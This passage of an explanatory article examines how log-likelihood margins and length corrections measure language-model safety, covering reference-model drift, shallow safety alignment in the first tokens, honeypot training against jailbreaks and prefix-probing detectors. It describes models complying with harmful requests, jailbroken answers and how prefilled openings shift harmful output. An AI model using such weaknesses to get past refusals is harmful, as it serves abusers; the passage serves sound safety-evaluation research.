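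The benchmark's design makes the role of length even harder to see. Lambert and colleagues aimed for preferred responses that were about as long as the rejected ones or shorter, because reward models were known to favour long answers. In one group of chat pairs, the preferred responses average 1,790 characters and the rejected ones 1,774. This design prevents a scorer from doing well merely by choosing the longer text. But raw log-likelihood is biased towards shorter text, so it can still gain accuracy wherever the preferred response is the shorter one. The length rule also cannot hold throughout the safety section, because some of the rejected responses there are one-sentence refusals.

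The comparison also depends on having the right reference model. When Lambert and colleagues used a similar but different base model, accuracy fell to about the level of random guessing. The tails cancel only if the two models predict them almost equally well. A consistent disagreement of 0.1 nats per token would add about 30 nats over the 299-token tail, nearly twice the difference in behaviour between S and C. Developers don't always say which reference model they used, as with the Qwen chat models in the test. All three scored 25 to 36 points higher on the Chat section without the reference, perhaps because it was the wrong one.

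*RM-Bench* (2024) tested how well nearly 40 reward models could detect subtle differences in content and resist differences in style. DPO models, which provide implicit rewards, did better than reward models trained as classifiers. But when style favoured the wrong response, even the best reward models struggled to beat random guessing.

### A change in the margin is not the margin

Even with no drift at all, a comparison with a reference model measures how far the trained model has moved, not where it started. Simko, Pandey and colleagues (*Training with Honeypots*, 2026) ran into this problem while trying to make successful attacks on a model less useful. They wrote "honeypot" responses, which look harmful to automated judges but contain no usable instructions, and trained models to prefer these to real harmful answers. A model that an attacker had broken would then be more likely to produce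 nonsense.

Simko and colleagues score responses by mean log-likelihood per token, so their problem with the reference model is not caused by drifts adding up. Honeypots often contain nonsensical sentences, and the reference model usually gives them a much lower likelihood than a real harmful answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the reference gives the honeypot −3.0 nats per token and the harmful answer −1.0, so the honeypot's margin over the harmful answer is −2.0. After training, the scores are −2.2 and −1.2, a margin of −1.0. The standard DPO loss falls because the margin has risen by 1.0, but the trained model still gives the harmful answer a higher likelihood. Simko and colleagues therefore dropped the reference model from their preference loss and required the honeypot to score higher than the harmful answer under the trained model itself.

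Tan, Valvoda and colleagues (2024) show in *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models* that, in a large sample of text from an aligned model, the average reward and the average log-likelihood under the reference model trade off linearly. The trained model's log-likelihood equals the reference model's log-likelihood plus the reward divided by β, up to a constant. Its average over a large sample settles near a fixed value, so when one part is higher, the other must be lower. The result also covers the implicit reward of DPO, so a high implicit reward can mean that the text is improbable under the reference model rather than especially likely under the trained model.

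The starting point matters whenever someone reads a safety score's margin as a measure of how a model behaves now. These examples again leave out all drift, so each margin comes from the openings alone. Model P is a partly trained version of C that refuses 5% of the time, and model S′ is a slightly weakened version of S.

| Model | Reference | Margin relative to the reference (nats, invented) | What the model does |
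|---|---|---|---|
| C | C | 0 | Complies nearly always |
| P | C | +4.1 | Complies 95% of the time |
| S | C | +16 | Refuses nearly always |
| S | S | 0 | Refuses nearly always |
| S′ | S | −2 | Complies about once in 1,100 attempts |

P has a positive margin but is unsafe, and ranking by these margins would put it above S′, which has a negative margin but is much safer. The relative margin does show whether a particular round of training made a model safer, and the signs in the table are all correct for that purpose. Problems arise when someone treats zero as the boundary between safe and unsafe, or compares models that started from different references.

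The same limit applies to ranking accuracy based on implicit rewards. In the study led by Rafailov and Chittepu, this accuracy had little or no relation to the quality of DPO models' summaries, measured by how often GPT-4 preferred them to human summaries. The study didn't test safety.

Adding the reference model's own margin to the relative margin would restore the starting point, but the sum is the raw margin, which includes all 295.7 nats from length and predictability. It is better to add only the reference model's log-odds of refusing. These are −7 for C, and adding the relative margin of 16 gives 9, which is correct for S. This method needs a separate estimate of how often the reference model refuses, and it works only if the two tails have not drifted.

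## What length corrections exist, and what does each assume?

A length correction replaces the plain sum of log-probabilities with a score that should not fall just because a text is longer. Each scheme assumes how much an extra token normally lowers the log-likelihood, and it goes wrong when the two responses being compared don't fit that assumption. Some schemes are used to score finished models, while others change the loss in preference training. In the formulas below, $\ell$ is the log-likelihood of a response and $T$ is its number of tokens.

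### Corrections that use length alone

The most common correction divides by the number of tokens, which gives the mean log-likelihood:

$$s_{\text{mean}} = \frac{\ell}{T}.$$

Averaging log-likelihood per token is fair if a model with no preference between the two responses would find them equally predictable per token. A stock refusal and an original harmful answer don't meet that condition. In model S, which nearly always refuses, the refusal averages −0.28 nats per token and the harmful answer −1.03, a margin of 0.75. In model C, which nearly always complies, the averages are −0.86 and −1.00, a margin of 0.14, so C still looks safe. The harmful answer's 288 extra tokens no longer add up, but its later tokens still average −1.0 nats, while the refusal's average only −0.3. If the refusal's later tokens also averaged −1.0, the margins would be 0.11 for S and −0.50 for C, and both would have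 the correct sign.

*Recompute or Reuse?* (2026), a study of how models that take both images and text reconsider their answers, uses a margin of this kind to reduce the advantage of shorter candidates. The researchers also compare option letters only with option letters, and written-out answers only with written-out answers, which leaves a smaller length difference to correct. They use the logistic function to turn the margin into a share between 0 and 1, and they warn that this share expresses a preference between two fixed candidates and is not a calibrated probability. For example, the refusal's share would be 68% for S and 53% for C, although S refuses nearly every time and C refuses about once in 1,100 attempts.

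Token counts depend on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, so two models can assign different lengths to the same sentence. Dividing by the number of bytes, $B$, avoids this:

$$s_{\text{byte}} = \frac{\ell}{B}.$$

Some evaluators divide by characters, which is equivalent to dividing by bytes for plain English text but not for Chinese, where one character usually takes three bytes. Dividing by bytes assumes that both texts are equally predictable per byte. Suppose the refusal has 4 bytes per token and the harmful answer, with its longer words, has 4.5. The margins are then 0.16 for S and 0.007 for C. If the harmful answer has 5 bytes per token, C's margin becomes −0.015. The sign of C's margin therefore depends on word length, which has nothing to do with whether the model complies. Evaluators often don't report choices like this one. Biderman and colleagues credit the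 report on the first Llama models with documenting how its log-likelihoods were normalized, which they say is more information than such reports usually give.

A more flexible version divides by a power of the length:

$$s_{\text{power}} = \frac{\ell}{T^{a}}.$$

With $a = 0$ this is the raw log-likelihood, and with $a = 1$ it is the mean. The exponent has to match how log-likelihood falls with length in the texts being scored, and there may be no such exponent. For the 12-token refusal and the 300-token harmful answer, the score has the right sign for both models only if $a$ is between about 1.05 and 1.41. For the earlier reversed pair, a 200-token safe explanation and a 20-token unsafe reply, $a$ has to be between about 0.85 and 1.03. These ranges don't overlap, so any exponent gives the wrong sign for at least one model on at least one of the pairs.

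Adding back a fixed number of nats per token does better on these examples:

$$s_{\text{linear}} = \ell + cT.$$

For the first pair, $c$ must be between 1.00 and 1.06, and for the reversed pair between 0.95 and 1.04. A value of 1.02 gives the right sign in all four cases. But this works because nearly every token in the long responses has a surprisal of exactly 1 nat. On the first pair, an evaluator would need to know the typical surprisal to within a few hundredths of a nat, and surprisal in real text is much less regular.

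One could also divide the whole margin by an estimate of its statistical uncertainty, so that pairs with long, noisy responses count for less in an average. If each token's surprise varied independently with a standard deviation of 1 nat, the uncertainty over 312 tokens would be about 17.7 nats, and S and C would score 17.3 and 16.3. Dividing a margin by a positive number can't change its sign, so C would look safe whatever the estimate.

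### Subtracting a baseline

Pointwise mutual information takes a different approach. It measures how much the prompt raises the probability of a response, by subtracting the log-likelihood of the same response after a neutral prompt $x_0$:

$$s_{\text{PMI}} = \log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi(y \mid x_0).$$

The neutral prompt may be empty or a generic phrase such as "Answer:". A long or oddly worded text is improbable after either prompt, so the subtraction should remove the effects of length and odd wording. It removes them fully only if the prompt doesn't change how predictable the wording is.

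Suppose the neutral prompt gives the refusal −14 nats and the harmful answer −420 in both models. Under S, the refusal then scores −3.3 + 14 = 10.7 and the harmful answer scores −308 + 420 = 112, a margin of −101.3. Under C, the scores are 3.7 and 121, a margin of −117.3. Both models now look unsafe, although both looked safe on raw log-likelihoods. Their margins still differ by 16 nats, because the correction subtracts 406 nats from both.

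The harmful answer gains so much because it is about the request. A question about phishing emails, for instance, makes the words "login page" more likely. In the example, the request lowers the harmful answer's average surprisal per token from 1.4 nats to about 1.0, and this reduction adds up over 300 tokens. A stock refusal fits almost any harmful request, so this particular request does little to raise its likelihood. If the model itself wrote the answer in response to the prompt, the expected gain at each position is again a KL divergence and cannot be negative, so longer answers tend to gain more. Both models get the right sign here only if the harmful answer's log-likelihood under the neutral prompt is between −303 and −319 nats, and an evaluator has no reason to expect a value in so narrow a range.

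Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, compared this scheme with division by characters and with no correction. They wanted to find which way of scoring multiple-choice tests gives developers the most useful signal while a model is still in training. Using 26 small models in four European languages, none trained for safety, they checked whether scores rose steadily with training, were clearly above chance, and ranked models consistently from one checkpoint to the next. Division by characters won 55% of comparisons between set-ups that differed in only one choice, a small advantage.

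In the small models, mutual information won 66% of comparisons on how clearly scores differed from chance, but only 18% on how steadily they rose with training. The first figure dropped to 17% in three larger models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Qian and colleagues treat the differences between small and large models as suggestive because they tested so few large ones. A score can also track training well without predicting what a model writes, so these win rates are weak evidence of which correction suits refusals.

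Choices like length normalization can together change how models rank. Two reasonable set-ups ranked six Norwegian models in nearly opposite orders, and the training corpus that came first under one came last under the other. The set-ups differed in four ways besides length normalization, so we can't tell how much of the reversal normalization caused.

*Choices Speak Louder than Questions* proposes a related score, the normalized probability shift by the question, meant to isolate the question's effect on each answer option. In its experiments, superficial features of the options could affect both raw and length-normalized log-likelihoods, while the new score stayed stable when the researchers modified the options.

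### Evidence of over-correction

Dividing a response's log-probability by its length can create a bias towards long answers. Oostermeijer (2026), in *Accuracy and Normalized Accuracy under Length Bias*, found that this happens frequently on multiple-choice benchmarks. This may be partly because the start of a response is often the hardest part to predict. Suppose the first token of each of two responses has a log-probability of −2 nats, and every later token has −1 nat. A 12-token response then averages −1.08 nats per token and a 300-token response averages −1.00, so the longer one scores higher.

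Real models show the same tendency. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024), a paper on a training method described below, measured how mean log-likelihood varies with length on held-out responses. After ordinary DPO training, the rank correlation was 0.59, so longer responses tended to have higher means. After SimPO training it was 0.34, about the same as in the model before preference training. Dividing by length therefore doesn't make the score independent of length, even in a model without preference training.

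Oostermeijer's alternative, Bayesian accuracy, starts from an explicit prior over answer length, which assigns a probability to each length before the evaluator looks at the candidates, and then computes the posterior probability of each candidate. This removes effects that grow linearly with length and requires no extra runs of the model. Across the benchmarks tested, it showed less length bias than either raw or length-normalized scoring. It is less clear whether it would help with S and C, because a refusal and a harmful answer differ in predictability per token as well as in length, and a prior on length contains no information about predictability.

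Atabuzzaman, Alomari and Thomas (2026), in *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, tested two corrections, dividing by length and mutual information. They asked models to identify birds and dogs in photographs, and wrote versions of each question in which the correct description was shorter or longer than the wrong ones. On the bird questions without species names, Qwen2.5-VL-7B was right 26.6% of the time when the correct option was shorter and 93.4% when it was longer. Dividing by length gave 41.9% and 85.8%, and mutual information gave 46.5% and 74.5%. In all four of their comparisons, applying either correction in full raised accuracy when the correct option was shorter and lowered it when the correct option was longer. Average accuracy across the two versions rose by less than 5 points at best, and sometimes fell with mutual information.

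These results show that a length correction can improve scores on one half of a test and worsen them on the other. A safety benchmark in which every refusal is short would cover only one half. The results do not show that dividing a raw sum by length overcorrects, because the uncorrected model already favoured long options. The direction of the effect is also puzzling. Log-probabilities are negative, so dividing by a larger power of length should favour long options more. Yet when the correct option was short, dividing by length helped more than dividing by length to the power 0.1.

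| Scheme for scoring | Formula | What it assumes | Remaining bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean per token | $\ell/T$ | Both texts are equally predictable per token | Towards stock phrases, and often towards longer texts |
| Mean per byte | $\ell/B$ | Both texts are equally predictable per byte | As above, and it also depends on word length and script |
| Power of length | $\ell/T^a$ | Log-likelihood falls as a known power of length | Towards short texts if $a$ is too small, long texts if too large |
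| Fixed amount per token | $\ell + cT$ | Every token costs about $c$ nats | Towards short texts if $c$ is too small, long texts if too large |
| Mutual information | $\ell - \ell_{\text{neutral}}$ | The prompt doesn't make the wording itself more predictable | Towards long texts that closely follow the prompt |
| Bayesian accuracy | Posterior under a prior on answer length | Length effects are linear and the prior is suitable | Less length bias than raw or mean scores in Oostermeijer's tests |

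### Averaging in preference training

SimPO, short for simple preference optimization, uses the mean log-likelihood as the reward and drops the reference model. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{T_w}\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{T_l}\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right)\right],$$

where $y_w$ is the preferred response, $y_l$ the rejected one, and $\gamma$ a target that the difference in reward should exceed. Meng and colleagues give two reasons for averaging. A summed log-likelihood would force the model to inflate the probability of long preferred responses. They also argue that the mean is close to the quantity that guides generation. This second reason is strongest for beam search, a method that keeps several candidate texts and often ranks them by their mean. When a model samples one token at a time, as chatbots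 usually do, nothing is divided by length.

A pair meets the target when its mean margin exceeds $\gamma/\beta$ nats per token. For one of their four settings, Meng and colleagues chose $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$, which gives a threshold of 0.5. S would pass with 0.75 and C would fail with 0.14. But their thresholds range from 0.12 to 0.80 across the four settings, so C would pass at the lowest and S would fail at the highest. They tuned these values for good performance in training, so a threshold that separated safe from unsafe models would do so by chance.

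Mean log-likelihood and implicit reward can rank the same pair of responses differently. Meng and colleagues examined training pairs in which a DPO-trained model gave the preferred response the higher implicit reward, and found that in almost half of them the model gave that response the lower mean log-likelihood. A report that a model "ranks the safe response higher" is therefore incomplete unless it names the score used.

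One can also keep the reference model and average the log-ratios. This is length-normalized DPO, which divides each implicit reward $\hat r$ by the length of its response before taking the difference:

$$\frac{\hat r(x,y_w)}{T_w} - \frac{\hat r(x,y_l)}{T_l}.$$

The 2026 technical report on Limite 1B uses this version, which assumes that a change in a response's probability should count in proportion to the share of the text it affects. That suits small drifts spread evenly over all the tokens, but a change confined to the opening of a long answer barely affects the score.

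In an appendix, Meng and colleagues tested whether averaging improves DPO. They measured how often GPT-4 Turbo preferred a model's answers to a fixed set of rival answers, with a statistical adjustment for length. When training started from a base version of Mistral, averaging raised this win rate from 15.1% to 21.0%. When it started from the instruction-tuned version, averaging lowered the rate from 26.8% to 21.7%. The preference data had a strong length bias in the first case, while preferred and rejected responses had similar lengths in the second. Meng and colleagues suggest that averaging adds little in the second case because the reference model already sets a separate target for each pair. With C as the reference, for example, DPO trains the model to raise the raw margin above C's 288.7 nats, which already reflects the lengths of the two responses.

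### Using the same number of tokens from each response

Two other methods leave the log-ratios as sums but limit how many tokens of the longer response count in full. Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, argue that DPO overestimates the reward of a pair when the preferred response is longer and underestimates it when the preferred response is shorter. Their remedy is to draw tokens at random from the longer response until both sides have the same number, $T_m = \min(T_w, T_l)$, and to sum the log-ratios of only these tokens:

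$$\beta\sum_{t \in \mathcal{S}_w}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w^t \mid x, y_w^{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w^t \mid x, y_w^{<t})} - \beta\sum_{t \in \mathcal{S}_l}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l^t \mid x, y_l^{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l^t \mid x, y_l^{<t})}, \qquad |\mathcal{S}_w| = |\mathcal{S}_l| = T_m.$$

Here $\mathcal{S}_w$ and $\mathcal{S}_l$ are the sampled positions. Each token keeps the probability it had in the full text, so the sample doesn't need to make sense as a sentence. The method assumes that a random sample of tokens represents the whole response. In the example, it would sample 12 of the 300 tokens in the harmful answer and include the opening 4% of the time. When S is scored relative to C, the margin is 16 nats in those 4% of draws and 7 nats in the rest.

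The average over many draws is 7.36 nats, 12 times the length-normalized margin of 0.61. On average, then, down-sampling gives the length-normalized DPO margin multiplied by the length of the shorter response. Individual draws vary, and Lu and colleagues want this variation. They considered averaging and then scaling up by the mean length of the two responses, but rejected this because averaging erases the differences among tokens. The scaling would also inflate the margin. In the example, it would multiply 0.61 by 156 and give about 96 nats, six times the actual difference in behaviour. They report that down-sampling improved on DPO by 5% to 12% in tests of general ability and answer quality.

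Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, keep the beginning of the longer response and reduce the weight of the rest. If $T_m$ is again the shorter length, the adjusted log-likelihood is

$$\hat\ell = \sum_{t=1}^{T_m}\log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) + \lambda\sum_{t=T_m+1}^{T}\log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}), \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1.$$

With $\lambda = 1$ this is ordinary DPO, and with $\lambda = 0$ all tokens past the shared length are ignored. (The paper calls this weight α.) The method assumes that the tokens beyond the shared length mostly reflect a preference for verbosity. That may be reasonable for a rambling answer to a harmless question, but it is riskier for safety, since a response can begin with a warning and then give harmful instructions.

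The method always keeps the opening, which makes it attractive for S and C. On raw log-likelihoods with $\lambda = 0$, the first 12 tokens of the harmful answer have a negative log-likelihood of 20 nats in S and 11 in C, and the margins are 16.7 and 0.7. C's margin is still barely positive because the refusal is made of stock phrases, but the 16-nat difference between the margins is no longer obscured by hundreds of other nats. Setting $\lambda = 0.5$ adds another 144 nats of length back to both margins.

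Liu and colleagues also offer a proof that DPO is sensitive to length, but the proof is weaker than it looks. They differentiate the loss with respect to the probability of each response and find that the derivative is larger for the less probable response, usually the longer one. But training changes a model through the gradients of log-probabilities, and the loss's derivatives with respect to the two log-probabilities are equal in size. Long responses can still dominate DPO training, but for a different reason, which Meng and colleagues give in their own analysis: the gradient for a long response is a sum over more tokens. Liu and colleagues report that their method made responses 10–40% shorter than DPO did.

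### A fixed penalty per token

Park and colleagues changed the objective from which DPO is derived. The model now earns $r(x,y) - \alpha T$, so each token costs it a fixed amount $\alpha$. Solving for the reward as before gives

$$r(x,y) = \alpha T + \beta\,\big[\log Z(x) + \log\pi^*(y \mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big],$$

and the quantity inside the logistic function of the loss becomes

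$$\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l) + \alpha(T_w - T_l).$$

The last term adds the length penalty back to recover people's judgement, because they judged the responses by $r$, without the penalty, while the model was trained with it. Although the term's sign seems to reward long preferred responses, the model has less to learn from a pair when the preferred response is longer, because the term already explains part of the preference, and more to learn when it is shorter.

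Meng and colleagues found that this penalty changed DPO's length-adjusted win rate by −0.6 to +2.3 points across four settings. The implicit rewards of Park and colleagues' models correlated with length on the models' own responses, with or without the penalty.

The penalty can also be applied after training, when ranking responses by implicit reward. The score is then $\hat r(x,y) - \alpha T$, which assumes that each token inflates the implicit reward by the same amount. The next table applies this and the other corrections to the examples of drift from the previous section. All three columns use the original C as the reference, and every drift is again 0.06 nats per later token.

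| Margin relative to C (nats, before multiplying by β; invented) | S, no drift | S, harmful tail likelier | C, all tails less likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Actual change in behaviour** | **16** | **16** | **0** |
| Sum, as in DPO | 16 | −1.94 | 17.28 |
| Mean per token | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.005 |
| Down-sampled, average of many draws | 7.36 | 6.64 | 0.06 |
| Extra tokens weighted by 0 | 16 | 15.34 | 0 |
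| Extra tokens weighted by 0.5 | 16 | 6.70 | 8.64 |
| Sum minus 0.06 nats per token | 33.28 | 15.34 | 34.56 |

The fixed penalty corrects the second case because it matches the drift. In the third case the drift has the opposite sign, so the same penalty doubles the error. Averaging and down-sampling both correctly show that C has hardly changed, an improvement on the plain sum. But the example favors them because its drifts are perfectly even. If the harmful answer drifted more per token than the refusal, as it might after training on similar texts, neither method would remove the difference.

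| Scheme for training | Change to the DPO reward | What it assumes | Remaining bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | Mean log-likelihood, no reference, target $\gamma$ | Preferred text should be more predictable per token | Towards predictable wording |
| Length-normalized DPO | Mean log-ratio | Changes count by their share of the text | Against changes confined to a few tokens of a long response |
| Down-sampling | Sum over equal numbers of random tokens | A few random tokens represent the whole | As above, with random noise |
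| Length-desensitized DPO | Extra tokens weighted by $\lambda$ | Text past the shared length is mostly verbosity | Towards longer or shorter texts with the drift if $\lambda$ is large; blind to late content if small |
| Length penalty | $\alpha(T_w - T_l)$ added to the reward difference | Each token has the same fixed cost | Towards shorter responses if $\alpha$ is too large |

Nearly all the tests of these training schemes measured helpfulness, summaries or general ability. Meng and colleagues say that SimPO doesn't explicitly consider safety and that their training data focus on helpfulness. A penalty that works well on those tests could have side effects in safety training, where length often correlates with the type of response. For example, in one pair, a 12-token refusal might be preferred to a 300-token harmful answer. In another, where the question is harmless, a 300-token answer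 might be preferred to a 12-token refusal. At the start of training, plain DPO gives both pairs the same weight, apart from the number of tokens in each response. With $\alpha = 0.01$, a value that Park and colleagues used for dialogue, the penalty gives the first pair about 18 times the weight of the second, so a model trained on both could learn to refuse harmful requests long before it learned to answer harmless ones.

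## What does a length-corrected score still confuse with safety?

Position and style still affect a log-likelihood score after it is divided by length. Safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a response, and their position gives them very little weight in the average over a long answer. Style matters because a stock refusal is easier to predict, token by token, than an original answer. Both affect the mean log-likelihood margins of model S, which nearly always refuses, and model C, which nearly always complies.

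| Part of the mean margin (nats per token, invented) | Model S | Model C |
|---|---|---|
| Opening of the refusal | 0 | −0.583 |
| Opening of the harmful answer | +0.030 | 0 |
| Later tokens of both responses | +0.722 | +0.722 |
| **Margin** | **0.752** | **0.138** |

The later tokens add the same 0.72 nats to both margins, which is the effect of style.

### How averaging dilutes the opening

S and C differ by 7 nats in the opening of the refusal and by 9 nats in the opening of the harmful answer. Dividing by the lengths of the two responses, 12 and 300 tokens, gives differences of 0.583 and 0.03 nats per token, so a nat in the refusal counts 25 times as much as a nat in the harmful answer. If each later token of the harmful answer became 0.03 nats easier to predict, the 9-nat difference would be canceled.

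The uneven weights make the score insensitive in the range that matters most, between rare compliance and compliance half the time. If a model H complies half the time, each opening has a log-probability of −0.69 and the mean margin is 0.67. This is only slightly below the 0.75 of S, although H complies about 4,000 times as often. The margin falls by 0.09 as compliance rises from about 0.01% to 50%, and by another 0.53 as it rises to 99.9%.

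Averaging over tokens also dilutes the opening of a long refusal. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* quotes a 325-token refusal by Llama-2-7B-Chat. In a refusal that long, the 7-nat difference would shrink to about 0.02 nats per token.

### Where safety training changes a model

The same paper measured how far safety-trained models differ from their base versions at each position of a response. It used 330 harmful instructions, each paired with a harmful answer written by a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo, and computed the KL divergence between the two versions' next-token predictions. For both Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, the divergence was much higher in the first few tokens than later.

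The trained models' refusals also began in much the same way. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases, and a Gemma model opened with "I am unable" in 96.7%. When the researchers started the base models' responses with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful responses fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma, without any training. Safety training can therefore achieve most of its effect on ordinary requests by making a few refusal tokens likely.

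Safety training does little to change a model's behavior beyond the first few tokens of a response. People who write example responses seldom begin a harmful answer and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, the model is graded on its own responses, which rarely begin harmfully once it has learned to refuse. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) argues mathematically that, because a base model that has begun a refusal already tends to continue it, the training gradients at late positions are small and each update mainly changes the early tokens.

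Under teacher forcing, the likelihoods of nearly all the harmful answer's 300 tokens therefore measure how well the model predicts the rest of a harmful answer that has already begun. Safety training has changed the model's predictions least in this situation.

But the later tokens do change somewhat. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, found that the divergence between the base and trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B fell from about 1.8 nats at the start of a response to about 0.5 within 20 tokens. If it stayed at 0.5 for another 280 tokens, it would add up to 140 nats, although the change on any one fixed text could be smaller or have the opposite sign. Among the tokens that the base model favoured more than the trained one, the most frequent were mainly formatting, such as line breaks, brackets and the end-of-text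 marker, rather than harmful words. Late in an answer, a length-corrected score may therefore partly measure a change in formatting.

Other training methods change the model's output beyond the first few tokens. *SAVeR²*, a method for models that reason before they answer, produced high divergence throughout the responses to safety prompts, according to the paper that introduces it (2026). The models in *ShallowDefend* (2026) write an assessment of the request, then a token that records their decision. Their divergence from an unaligned version was spread over the assessment, peaked near the decision token and then faded. For such models, a score computed from only the first few tokens would miss much of the effect of training.

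### Why do more harmful answers get higher scores?

Simko and colleagues computed mean log-likelihoods for about 5,000 harmful requests with fixed responses. The judge model StrongREJECT had scored each response from 0 (benign) to 1 (very harmful). They tested nine instruction-tuned models, which they call "base models" in the paper's heading. All nine gave the most harmful responses a higher mean log-likelihood than the least harmful ones.

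| Model | Harm score up to 0.3 | Harm score above 0.7 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | −3.54 ± 1.23 | −2.16 ± 0.53 | +1.38 |
| Gemma 7B | −2.86 ± 0.99 | −2.36 ± 0.48 | +0.50 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −2.10 ± 0.76 | −1.68 ± 0.34 | +0.42 |
| Gemma 2B | −2.62 ± 0.88 | −2.20 ± 0.41 | +0.42 |
| Llama 3 8B | −1.88 ± 0.61 | −1.56 ± 0.30 | +0.32 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −1.88 ± 0.64 | −1.60 ± 0.30 | +0.28 |
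| Qwen2.5 3B | −1.94 ± 0.68 | −1.70 ± 0.31 | +0.24 |
| Gemma 2 2B | −1.97 ± 0.67 | −1.75 ± 0.30 | +0.22 |
| Phi-3 Mini | −1.48 ± 0.58 | −1.29 ± 0.26 | +0.19 |

The values are in nats per token, with standard deviations. Responses with intermediate harm scores fell in between for every model.

Length could explain part of why these models appear to favour harmful content. Simko and colleagues divided by the number of tokens but report no other control for length, and they don't give the lengths of the responses in each group. The average can still be higher for long answers if the opening is improbable, because the later tokens dilute its effect. In S, where the harmful opening has a log-probability of −9 nats and every later token has one of −1, a 30-token harmful answer averages −1.27 nats per token and a 300-token one averages −1.03. This difference of 0.24, due entirely to dilution, is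 at least as large as the gap in three of the nine models.

The standard deviations are weak evidence in the same direction. They are smaller in the high-harm group for all nine models, and averages over longer texts vary less. If the surprise of each token varied independently, halving the standard deviation would take about four times as many tokens. But the low-harm group may be more mixed, with evasive, off-topic and confused responses, which would widen its spread at any length.

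A length-corrected score may also confuse fluency with safety. Simko and colleagues' nonsensical honeypots usually get a much lower probability than real harmful answers, yet StrongREJECT can score the two almost equally. In one example about malware, it gave the real answer 0.98 and the honeypot 0.91. Likelihood can therefore vary a lot with how much sense a text makes, even when the judged harm hardly changes. Six AI safety researchers rated a sample of the real harmful answers for making sense and gave them an average of 3.65 out of 4, so most of the data is coherent. The low-scoring responses could still be the incoherent ones.

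A detailed harmful answer also follows the request closely, which makes its words easier to predict from the prompt. Following the request closely tends to go together with harmfulness, but a detailed soup recipe follows its request just as closely. The data don't separate the effect of harmfulness from the effect of following the request, so they are poor evidence that harmfulness itself raises the score.

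The choice of harmful text can change a model's mean margin even when the model stays the same. Replacing a typical low-harm response with a typical high-harm one would lower the margin by 0.19 to 1.38 nats per token, compared with a total difference of 0.61 between S and C.

### Scores that read only short phrases

If the opening carries most of the information, scoring only the opening gives the right sign for both S and C. But real models have many possible openings, so someone has to choose which ones to score.

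Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Prefix Probing*, use a set of refusing phrases $\mathcal{R}$, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't provide help on that", and a set of agreeing phrases $\mathcal{A}$, such as "Of course, let's work through this step by step". The score of a prompt $x$ is the difference between their average mean log-likelihoods:

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{R}|}\sum_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \frac{\log \pi(r \mid x)}{T_r} \;-\; \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \frac{\log \pi(a \mid x)}{T_a}.$$

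A prompt counts as harmful if its score exceeds a threshold. Scoring takes little compute because the model processes the prompt only once and then scores a handful of short phrases. Yang, Guo and colleagues tested the method on eight open models and five datasets of harmful and harmless prompts. They report F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that penalizes both missed harmful prompts and false alarms. The average F1 ranged from 78.6 to 86.1 across the models, while the best of nine dedicated safety classifiers reached 85.6.

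The results depend heavily on the phrases. The researchers compared one hand-written set, shared by all the models, with phrases found by a separate search for each model. The search builds phrases token by token and keeps those whose mean log-likelihood differs most between harmful and harmless prompts. The comparison uses the AUC, the chance that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

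| Model | AUC, hand-written phrases | AUC, searched phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.912 | 0.915 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.685 | 0.871 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.654 | 0.827 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.299 | 0.840 |

With the hand-written phrases, Qwen3-8B usually gave harmless prompts the higher score. Phrases found for reasoning models also worked poorly on ordinary chat models, and vice versa. Yang, Guo and colleagues attribute this to differences in how the two kinds of model generate text.

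A high AUC here means that the score distinguishes harmful prompts from harmless ones, not that the model is safe. Suppose C assigns its refusal opening a log-probability of −7 nats after harmful prompts and −14 after harmless ones. The score could then identify every harmful prompt even if C answered nearly all of them.

The Logit-Margin Score compares words instead of whole phrases. Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, took it over from earlier work and used it to follow responses as a model writes them. It relies on a list of 21 compliance entries, such as "Sure", "Step 1" and "Tutorial", and a list of 26 refusal entries, such as "I cannot", "Sorry" and "policy". At each step $t$, the score averages the ten highest logits within each list and subtracts:

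$$\mathrm{LMS}_t = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{v \,\in\, \text{top 10 of } \mathcal{L}_{\text{comply}}} z_t(v) \;-\; \frac{1}{10}\sum_{v \,\in\, \text{top 10 of } \mathcal{L}_{\text{refuse}}} z_t(v).$$

Here $z_t(v)$ is the logit of token $v$. A positive value favours compliance, which is the opposite of the sign convention for a safety margin. The method splits longer entries into single tokens and ignores their order, so "Step 1" also puts the digit 1 on the compliance list.

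The test used 720 responses from four models to harmful requests in three disguised formats. Llama Guard 3 had labelled each response as harmful or not. The score separated harmful responses from the rest with an AUC of 0.680 when computed before the model wrote anything, and 0.771 when averaged over the first five generated tokens. A simple keyword check for refusals reached 0.748, and its uncertainty range overlaps with that of the five-token score.

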